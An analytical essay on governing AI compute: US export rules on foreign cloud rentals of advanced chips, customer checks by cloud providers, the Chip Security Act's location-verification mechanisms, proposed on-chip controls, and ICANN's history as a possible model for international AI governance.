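If the data centre cannot or will not answer the supplier's questions, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. The law firm Katten warns its clients that if they ship without doing so, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume they knew of a prohibited use. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, but suppliers can still apply for a licence, and BIS decides each application case by case.

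The exemption covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products, videos or posts to users based on what they have bought or looked at. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be worth a lot to Chinese online retailers and social media companies, some of which also develop language models.

Another part of the rule concerns smuggling more than renting. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final customer is, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is too high. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports that identify the parties, their ultimate parent companies, the destination, and the type and number of chips. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland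 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, probably because the rule restores older licence requirements for certain groups of countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones. According to National Law Review, it also maintains that large rentals to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. That claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that its rules did not cover computing services. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought at the time that it needed new powers from Congress, and a company challenging the rule in court could argue the same.

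*US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it when last reported. The bill would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority if it became law.

The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 relies on voluntary reporting. This could help the government learn how large clusters are normally used, and honest providers might welcome a safe way to raise suspicions. But a provider that earns most of its income from a customer it would rather not investigate has little reason to report anything.

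In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that went further than the 2026 rule in one respect. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. But it would have covered only American providers and the foreign companies that resell their services, while the 2026 rule also covers independent foreign data centres that have American chips. The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal, which seems to have stalled after President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duty in January 2025.

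### What a cloud provider can see

These measures all treat cloud providers as intermediaries between the government and the people who use the chips. Egan and Heim (2023) made an early case for this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the idea from banking and argued that rented compute can be controlled more precisely than chip sales. An exporter has little control over a chip once it is sold, but a cloud provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time.

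Egan and Heim also wanted the government to keep adjusting the threshold so that the checks applied only to frontier developers. The 2026 threshold is a fixed number, equivalent to about 760 H100s or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Unless BIS raises it, it will cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes four jobs that cloud providers could do for a regulator. They could protect customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report about their activities, and enforce the rules by refusing or ending service. The paper argues that providers could do much of this with information they mostly have already, without reading a customer's code or data.

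The bill is a provider's most useful information for estimating how much computing a customer has done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days is billed for 720,000 chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could do at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, or twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. The provider can therefore be sure that the customer did not pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on those chips that month, although the customer may have passed it by also using chips elsewhere.

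A provider can infer something about the type of work from network traffic and power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks. A cluster answering users' questions has more traffic with the outside world, and its load rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues think providers can often use these differences to distinguish large-scale training from inference. However, the good results Ansari reports came from cooperative customers, and a customer who wanted to hide a training run could add misleading traffic.

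The purpose of a job is much harder to infer. A model that predicts which molecules will be toxic could help a drug company avoid them or a weapons programme find them, and both jobs could use the same number of chip-hours and produce the same network traffic. To tell them apart, a provider would have to examine the data or the finished model, but customers often encrypt these and contracts usually forbid the provider from inspecting them. Even after examining them, the provider might not know how the customer planned to use the model.

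The November 2026 rule mostly avoids this problem because it depends on who the customer is and how many chips it can use, which providers can observe. The problem remains for the recommender exemption, because the provider needs to know what the chips are used for. A company could start with a real recommender system and later run a language model on the same chips. Its provider might notice a change in the traffic but not be sure what it meant.

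Customers' identities are also hard to verify. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers and data centres that they may have to check who owns their customers and who their customers' customers are. The customer on the contract may be a reseller, or a new company whose listed director is acting for someone else. Banks have checked their clients for decades and criminals still launder money through shell companies, so some restricted companies will surely get through these checks.

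### Does renting answer the argument from borders?

The argument from borders is based on the fact that a state cannot inspect beyond its own border. The rule gets around this limit without sending anyone abroad. A data centre in Thailand must answer its supplier's questions to get more chips, and the supplier must keep the answers because it is subject to US law. BIS can investigate the supplier, so it can learn something about the data centre's customers from the supplier's records.

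So the argument's conclusion is too strong, though it is uncertain how much BIS will learn. A data centre with no restricted customers does not have to send BIS regular reports about its rentals, and the supplier keeps the records of its checks on file until BIS asks for them. By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and the deadline for existing rentals was more than two months away.

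A rule on foreign data centres also covers only part of China's AI compute. If a fifth of that compute is abroad, as ChinaTalk estimates, the other four-fifths are in China, where the rule cannot help BIS see how it is used. The rule will not help BIS find a cluster of smuggled chips in Shenzhen or one that Huawei built with its own chips.

Host governments can do things that BIS can't. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Malaysia can send inspectors to check those figures, and BIS may be able to find out who the customers are. Together they could learn much more about a Malaysian cluster than either could alone, which somewhat supports the view that no single government can oversee such clusters by itself.

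### Foreign providers, local law and allies

BIS depends on the honesty of companies that profit from the rentals it wants to control. It has no inspectors permanently at foreign data centres, and a provider that already has all the chips it needs might quietly keep a Chinese customer. However, cloud companies have to buy newer chips every few years to stay competitive, and BIS can block those purchases or blacklist the company. This threat is strong for a large provider with many customers, but weaker for a company set up to serve a single Chinese client, because its owners can close it when BIS starts looking into it. Such companies are also the most likely to break the rule.

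Complying with US rules may also require a provider to break a contract or a law in its own country. Customer contracts often protect confidential information, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they now need. Privacy law may limit what a provider can disclose about the people who own a customer. Under rules in place since 2021, China's commerce ministry can forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified, so a provider with business in both China and the United States could be unable to obey one country's law without breaking the other's.

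Privacy concerns can be answered fairly well, because a supplier needs to know who owns a customer and how much capacity it rents, but does not need to see the customer's data. Individuals and small companies also fall well below the licensing threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s all year would cost about $13 million. Providers can write disclosure terms into new contracts, as banks do, but a provider that receives a direct order from Beijing will still have to choose between its Chinese customers and its American chips.

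The hardest complaint to answer is that the rule makes other countries subject to Washington's discretion. A Malaysian cloud company now needs an American licence to buy advanced chips for Malaysian customers, while an American competitor in the same city can buy them without one if the exporter reports the sale. The rule's chip design provisions also affect closer partners. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without existing approval face immediate disruption. BIS also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports or downgrading their status under US export law.

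Defenders of the rule can reply that it is much narrower than the AI Diffusion rule, which BIS has formally withdrawn. BIS also says it will consider how good a country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement, so a government can improve its companies' chances. This makes the rule less arbitrary, but the United States still sets the standard and judges whether a country has met it. Malaysia can send BIS a comment by January, but BIS does not have to accept it.

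## Location checks on exported chips

The export controls and the rental rule both depend on which country a chip is in, and BIS usually has to rely on what it is told. Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is in the country its owner claims. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would require such a check on advanced AI chips sold abroad.

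### What the Chip Security Act would require

Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). They wanted to catch smugglers, and they argued that good checks could also let the United States relax its export rules and send larger shipments to partner countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

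In June the lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version as an amendment to the House defence bill. Congress had not published the final defence bill by 4 December. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the three chip bills changed little in the last negotiations, so the June text is probably a good guide to the final text.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The term is broader than it sounds, since Commerce could accept any of these:

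- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations, in which an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, confirms that it can account for all its chips (an American company must also certify that it has kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal)
- signals, or pings, between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

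Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An attestation would suit Microsoft or Amazon, which run their own data centres abroad, while a little-known reseller might have to accept pings or inspections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that audits also work for data centres with no outside network connection.

The last column of this table assumes that the president signs the Act at the end of December 2026:

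| Time after enactment | What Commerce must or may do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the checks | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Report on whether chips need better mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Up to 2 years after that | Require the better mechanisms, if it chooses | December 2030 |

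Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these deadlines are far too long. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first checks. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The text of the Act supports both objections.

The June version is also weaker than the one the committee approved in March. The March text required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may" do so. Without that duty, BIS might not hear about a missing chip until it asked.

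Shao (2026) criticized the bill more broadly in a New York University law journal, saying that its language was ambiguous and that it lacked ways to enforce it. The June text does make any breach a violation of existing export control law, subject to the same penalties. But it still leaves Commerce to decide which techniques are "feasible and appropriate", and that decision matters more than anything else in the bill.

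The Act has large gaps. It does not cover chips in the United States, and apparently would not cover a chip that a foreign data centre had bought before the rule and never moved. Commerce could also waive the checks if foreign chips without them were available in large enough numbers to put American companies at an undue disadvantage. Like the foreign direct product rule, the checks depend on buyers having few good alternatives to American chips.

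### How a ping limits the distance

Ping-based verification uses "landmark" servers, which are computers in places that the verifier already knows. A check on a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur could work like this:

1. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
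3. The server uses a matching public key to confirm that this chip signed this number.
4. The server measures the time between the challenge and the reply, and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, the calculation is:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

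If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km from the server. Kuala Lumpur is a little over 300 km from Singapore, so the result is consistent with the owner's claim. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the result rules it out, provided that the chip's key is still secret. The result doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and part of Sumatra are also within 500 km. Pings from more servers would narrow the area.

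A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. Cables do not run in straight lines, and network equipment adds delays. Each extra millisecond raises the maximum distance by 100 km. If a congested network made the reply from Kuala Lumpur take 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km, including parts of southern China. A chip might also fail to reply because it is broken or switched off. Investigators would have to follow up such cases by other means.

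CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, that distance corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond. Most checks don't need such precision, but some would come close. Hanoi is just over 100 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China. The system therefore needs more servers near some borders than near others.

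GPS is more precise than delay-based checks but less suitable. AI Frontiers explains that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and are too easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed delay-based checks despite their lower precision because delays are harder to falsify. These checks also reveal less about the customer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the pings they use give no exact location and do not expose the data on the chip.

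### CSET's comparison

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen published in September 2026, compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, pings and methods that estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

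Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods were not secure enough, and that some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers compared the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and nobody knows how much smuggling there is, but the researchers varied the scenarios so widely that one wrong assumption is unlikely to reverse it.

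CSET calls the cost of a ping system "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That seems low for a system that has to track many chips through several owners, though it may be about right for a trial.

According to the study, location checks would give BIS leads to investigate and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET also thinks supporters have given too little attention to the shortcomings. Pings need a working network connection and a chip whose security is intact, and a warning is of little use unless someone investigates it.

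CSET has four main recommendations. BIS should first let companies choose how to verify locations, and decide after a testing period whether to require a particular method. One organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. A trusted third party should run the servers. Inspectors should visit sites to follow up leads from the pings.

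Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using a chip, so BIS would still need the customer checks in its November rule to find Chinese companies that rent chips in Kuala Lumpur.

### Can the industry do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

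Nvidia's products support Foster's story, which would be weak evidence by itself because he wants the bill to pass. By December 2025 the company had privately demonstrated software that estimated a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool generally available in May 2026, two months after the industry association's statement.

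On 30 November, shortly before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, which is probably about 1% of the world's AI compute or less. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse to comply. Nvidia has not given a start date.

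A basic location check therefore looks feasible when the customer cooperates, but nobody has published evidence of how well such a system works against an owner who wants to deceive it.

*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press in May 2025, argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale. The June text doesn't require real-time tracking. Commerce needs to know whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, and an occasional check may be enough for that.

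### What is still research

A regulator might want to learn more from a chip than its location. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have functional prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototypes, and the last category is "speculative".

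| What the mechanism would do | Mechanism | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Show how many chips a customer rents and for how long | Cloud billing records | Currently deployable |
| Find large sites from their electricity use | Power monitoring | Currently deployable, but only for rough detection |
| Count the operations a chip performs | On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Show which training run produced a model | Cryptographic proof of training | Among the least mature |
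| Stop a chip from working without permission | Hardware enforcement, such as remote licensing | Among the least mature |

Metering would be very useful for compute thresholds because an inspector could compare a developer's reported total with the chips' own counts. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. But engineers designed them for debugging, and people can access them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat.

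Other designs would add hardware. One would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure and route the chip's instructions and data through it. This processor would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but the whole design would depend on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

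Proof of training would let a developer use cryptography to show that a particular computation had produced a particular model, ideally without handing over the model or its data. Remote licensing would go further by requiring a chip to have a valid licence to keep working. The licensor could refuse to renew the licence or limit the number of operations.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and another 4 years to deploy them widely. If they had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would be common between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, any law will have to rely on records, inspections and location checks.

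Ansari also thinks regulators should aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals, rather than expect hardware that nobody can break. This is a sensible standard, because a government with physical possession of a chip has plenty of time and money to attack it.

### Backdoors and shutdowns

China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could be backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies that they are. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the American industry group ITI argues that a government mandate for location checks would make foreign customers suspect American control and look for other suppliers, though it accepts that companies may have good reasons to verify locations themselves.

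Supporters reply that a ping reveals a chip's identity and its approximate distance from a server, but does not let anyone read the chip's data or turn it off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

That claim is too strong. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which limits where a chip will work), physical hardware changes for location checks, or anything that meaningfully weakens the chip's cybersecurity. But this doesn't necessarily ban those measures, and the same list preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers. A later administration could try to use those powers to require a shutdown mechanism, or ask Congress for new powers.

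Technical measures also can't easily remove China's suspicion. Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program that only reads data from the server, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Outsiders can therefore inspect that program, but not all of the chip and its firmware. A foreign government that expects American policy to change may worry more about a future update than about today's software.

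Buyers might accept the checks more readily if they got something in return. The original bill raised the possibility of larger shipments, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* made a similar but more specific proposal. It would cut the number of chips that a company in certain less trusted countries could import under a licence exception from 1,700 to 200 H100-equivalents a year, but allow imports up to the old limit if the company met conditions. Operators of small data centres would then have a commercial reason to accept verification, although they might reasonably feel they were only getting back what they already had.

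### Who should hold the data?

Nvidia now holds the data, because Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can use the results to show BIS where their chips are. This is practical because Nvidia knows its own chips best. But Nvidia earns money from the customers it would have to report, and its records do not cover other companies' chips.

BIS has no such commercial interest and can punish a company that breaks the rules. The June text would let Commerce record the location and current user of every covered chip and require companies to supply the information. Over several years, this could become a fairly complete register of new American AI chips abroad. The register would also be an attractive target for spies. Some countries' privacy or data-localisation laws might restrict what their companies could send to Washington. The text directs Commerce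 to be flexible about such laws but doesn't specify how.

The trusted third party that CSET proposes would avoid the chipmaker's conflict of interest. But because BIS would certify it, a government in Southeast Asia would probably still see it as part of the American system.

A treaty body could use the same servers and signed replies. Rehman wants the American record to be mandatory partly because it could help verify a future treaty, but other countries would have little reason to trust a list that one government had compiled. They could ask the treaty body to send its own pings, which would require the manufacturers' cooperation and landmark servers in many countries. To cover the two countries with the most compute, the body would also need access to chips in the United States, which the Act exempts, and to Chinese chips with comparable keys.

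A neutral non-profit could get some of this access by contract. Chipmakers could give it their public keys, and data centres could agree to its checks as a condition of buying chips. It could measure distances as well as any government. But if a chip stopped replying, the non-profit could not search a building or block the next shipment, so it would have to alert a government that could. A Malaysian data centre might still prefer the non-profit to a server run for BIS, especially if Malaysia received the same alerts as the United States.

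## ICANN and the internet's naming system

ICANN is a private non-profit in California that keeps the internet's master list of domain names. It also coordinates the numerical addresses behind the names, though regional registries hand most of those out. No treaty backs it, and no government has supervised it since October 2016. In an op-ed previewed by Axios (2024), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named ICANN and the International Atomic Energy Agency as possible models for governing AI.

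### From a name to an address

Computers on the internet reach each other by numerical addresses. The domain name system translates names that people can remember into those addresses, and no single computer holds the whole directory. Suppose someone in Nairobi types www.example.org into a browser, and her internet provider's lookup server, called a resolver, has no recent answer in its memory:

1. The resolver asks a root server where to find the servers for .org.
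2. The root server replies with the addresses of the .org servers.
3. The resolver asks one of these about example.org, and gets the addresses of the servers that the owner of example.org has chosen.
4. One of the owner's servers gives the website's numerical address, and the browser connects to it.

Endings such as .org, .com and .ru are top-level domains. The root zone is a small file that lists all of the more than 1,400 top-level domains and the servers responsible for each. Twelve organisations, including ICANN, NASA, Verisign and the University of Maryland, run the root servers from well over a thousand sites. Resolvers can store the root servers' answers for up to two days, so most lookups never reach a root server.

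No general law makes internet providers use this root zone, and anyone can publish a different one. In a comment on his CircleID article, *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Chris McElroy, who took part in early working groups on internet governance, recalls that people did so years ago. Users had to change their computers' settings to see the alternative domains, and few bothered, because websites there were invisible to everyone else. If two roots contained .biz, the same .biz name could lead to two different websites. Providers use ICANN's root zone mainly because all the other providers do.

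### Who can change the root

ICANN does not normally start a change to a country's entry. If the manager of Kenya's domain, .ke, wanted to move it to new servers, the change would go through these steps:

1. The manager sends a request to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), a set of record-keeping functions that ICANN performs through an affiliate.
2. IANA staff check that the request comes from the domain's authorised contacts and that the new servers work. If a different organisation is to take over the domain, they also look for support within the country, and ICANN's board reviews whether they followed the procedure.
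3. Verisign, an American company under contract to ICANN, edits the root zone, signs it cryptographically and distributes it to the organisations that run the root servers.

Until 2016 the US Commerce Department had to approve each change before Verisign made it.

ICANN also avoids deciding which places count as countries by using a list of two-letter codes from the International Organization for Standardization, which takes its country names from the UN. A body that registered computing clusters by country would face the same question about Taiwan, and could use the same list.

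### Contracts in place of laws

ICANN has much more power over generic domains, such as .com and .org, than over country domains. Each generic domain is run by a registry, which signs an agreement with ICANN, as do the registrars that sell names to the public. These agreements contain rules on matters such as trademark disputes and transfers between registrars, and customers accept many of these rules when they buy a name. If a registrar breaks its agreement, ICANN can withdraw its accreditation and move its customers to another registrar. The registrar can then no longer sell .com names, which would put many registrars out of business.

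Most country domains have no comparable contract. Their managers set their own rules under local law.

The contracts also fund ICANN. Registries and registrars together pay it less than a dollar a year for each generic name, while managers of country domains mostly contribute voluntarily. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, explains in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN can collect this income because each name must be unique, so someone has to keep the record and can charge for it. ICANN therefore doesn't have to ask governments for money, but it depends on the industry it oversees.

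ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) forbid it to regulate services that use domain names, or the content of those services, except where its defined mission allows. It cannot decide, for example, whether a website may publish propaganda. Its mission does cover some abuse of the naming system, and since April 2024 its contracts have required registries and registrars to act against domain names used for phishing or malware.

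### The board, the communities and the governments

ICANN is the standard example of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make rules together and governments do not have the final say. Its board has 16 voting members. A nominating committee drawn from ICANN's communities chooses eight of them. The organisations for generic names, country domains and numerical addresses choose two each, a body for individual internet users chooses one, and the chief executive has the remaining seat.

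More than 180 governments belong to an ICANN advisory committee, whose advice carries some weight. If no member government formally objects to a piece of advice, ICANN's board needs ten of its 16 votes to reject it and must then look for a compromise. Brazil and Peru used the committee to oppose Amazon's application for .amazon. The board rejected the application, but a review panel ruled against the board over how it had made that decision, and Amazon got the domain in 2020, eight years after applying.

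Anyone harmed by a board decision can ask the board to reconsider, or take the case to an independent panel of arbitrators. The panel rules on whether ICANN broke its own bylaws or articles of incorporation, not on who should get a domain. Since 2016 ICANN's main communities, acting together, have also been able to reject its budget, remove directors or dismiss the whole board, though they have never dismissed a board.

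### How the United States let go

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, took part in many of the disputes over ICANN. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, he traces ICANN to a 1997 Clinton administration policy. The administration wanted contracts to govern the internet's names, rather than national regulators or the UN's telecommunication agency, so it asked the internet community to set up a non-profit. ICANN began work in 1998, but the Commerce Department kept its power over the root because few people trusted the new body. ICANN did little to earn that trust. It let internet users elect some directors, but when several critics won seats, the rest of the board excluded them from decisions and later abolished the elections.

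Other governments objected that one state had a power over the internet that they lacked. In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise its treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving all states equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but withdrew the text when the United States and its allies resisted. The conference did adopt a non-binding resolution that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, but ICANN's powers stayed the same. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign the revised treaty, 89 did so, but the United States, Japan and most of Europe did not.

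Mueller still thinks the conference mattered. The American delegation was defending governance without governments while its own government controlled ICANN, and other states kept pointing this out. He believes this criticism convinced the Obama administration to give up its role. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance added to the pressure, although Mueller says the surveillance had nothing to do with control of ICANN.

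When the Commerce Department announced its plan in March 2014, it required any proposal to have broad support from the internet community and to preserve multistakeholder governance, the security of the naming system and the openness of the internet. It would not accept another government or an intergovernmental body in its place. According to Mueller, the department also required ICANN to reform its accountability, which led to a complete overhaul of the bylaws. Marby (2016), ICANN's new chief executive, assured American internet companies that ICANN's communities could now keep its staff to a "narrow technical remit".

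Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents argued that Obama was giving the internet to Russia and China. The companies disagreed and backed the plan in *An Open Letter to Congress from U.S. Business* (Internet Association, 2016). The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and internet users noticed no difference. ICANN remains a Californian corporation, so it is still subject to American courts and sanctions law.

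The US government voluntarily gave up exclusive control of something the whole world uses, which governments rarely do. But it gave up only a power of approval that it had mostly treated as a formality. It uses its controls on chips against a rival, and would have far more to lose by handing those over to a non-profit.

### The UN's 2025 review

In a UN review that ended on 17 December 2025, governments again considered who should run the internet. They agreed in the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", and they made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum is an annual UN meeting, open to all stakeholders, that discusses policy but cannot make binding decisions.

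According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, the review came close to failing. Russia and some developing countries wanted a separate track at the forum where governments would negotiate recommendations. Opponents thought this would destroy the forum's character, and the compromise was to request only a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part. The United States had seemed likely to demand a vote, but it let the document pass by consensus while distancing itself from many paragraphs. The main bloc of developing countries, with China, complained that the text gave governments no larger role.

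ICANN's model has survived both attempts to give states more say. But governments support it less fully than the text suggests, since they excluded everyone else from the talks where they negotiated their endorsement of open participation.

### Ukraine asks ICANN to disconnect Russia

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov, asked ICANN to impose what he called sanctions on Russia's part of the naming system (Fedorov, 2022). According to Silicon UK, five million domain names were at stake. Göran Marby refused on ICANN's behalf on 2 March. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces Fedorov's letter and Marby's reply.

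| Fedorov's request | Marby's answer | What ICANN could physically have done |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke .ru, .рф and .su | Global policies do not let ICANN disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative | Ask Verisign to delete the entries, after which most resolvers would have lost the sites within about two days |
| Help revoke the certificates that secure connections to sites under these domains | Other organisations issue the certificates, and ICANN has no part in it | Nothing |
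| Shut down four root servers in St Petersburg and Moscow | Independent operators maintain the root servers | Probably switch them off, since they had the address of the root service that ICANN itself runs |

Marby's strongest argument was that the system could not run on one country's requests about operations inside another, and that agreeing to them would permanently damage trust in it. ICANN existed to make the internet work, so others should not use its position to stop the internet from working. Its mission did not include punishing anyone, "regardless of the provocations".

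His answer about the root servers was incomplete, but the omission made little difference. If ICANN had switched off the four servers, Russian resolvers would have sent their queries to copies elsewhere.

Deleting the domains would have had a large effect, but mostly on people it was not meant to target. Fedorov wanted to stop propaganda, but Russian providers could have kept state media online at home by loading an old copy of the root zone. A 2019 Russian law had already provided for a national version of the naming system. People abroad, who mostly use the common root, would have lost access to both government and independent Russian sites. CircleID's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022) also argued that Ukrainian networks could block Russian addresses themselves if attacks came from those addresses.

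According to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, ICANN's community broadly supported the refusal. ICANN still helped Ukraine in ways its rules allowed. Botterman (2022), the board's chair, reported that the board had set aside an initial $1 million for emergency internet access and expected it to go mainly to users in Ukraine. ICANN also used a clause in its registrar contract to let registrars give people in the region more time to renew their domain names.

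ICANN was probably right to refuse, because its list is useful only while even countries at war with each other accept it. But a body that controls access to compute would sometimes have to grant such a request. Suppose a state started a training run above a limit it had agreed to, and the other states asked the coordinator to cut off that state's supply of chips. A coordinator with ICANN's rules would have to refuse because it had no authority to impose sanctions.

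### Why compute has no root

ICANN can manage without force because each network gains by using the same root list as the others. If 99 of 100 networks use that list and the last one leaves, its customers may type a name and reach the wrong site, or none at all. Operators of computing clusters lack this incentive to join, because a cluster needs chips, electricity and engineers but doesn't need anyone else to recognise it. Even if the operators of 99 of 100 data centres register with a coordinator and accept its limits, the last operator can stay out and train its models just as fast. It may even gain an advantage, because its competitors have agreed to hold back.

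Mok similarly argues that the internet's founders hoped for "one world, one Internet", whereas most governments would rather have several competing AI systems, preferably including one of their own.

ICANN's existing role in the naming system wouldn't give it power over data centres either. CircleID's *How the AI Computing Paradigm Is Deconstructing Internet Governance* argues that large cloud companies increasingly use their own software to route AI requests to spare chips and nearby copies of a model. Even if this is overstated, a company can train a model on a private cluster without giving the cluster a public name.

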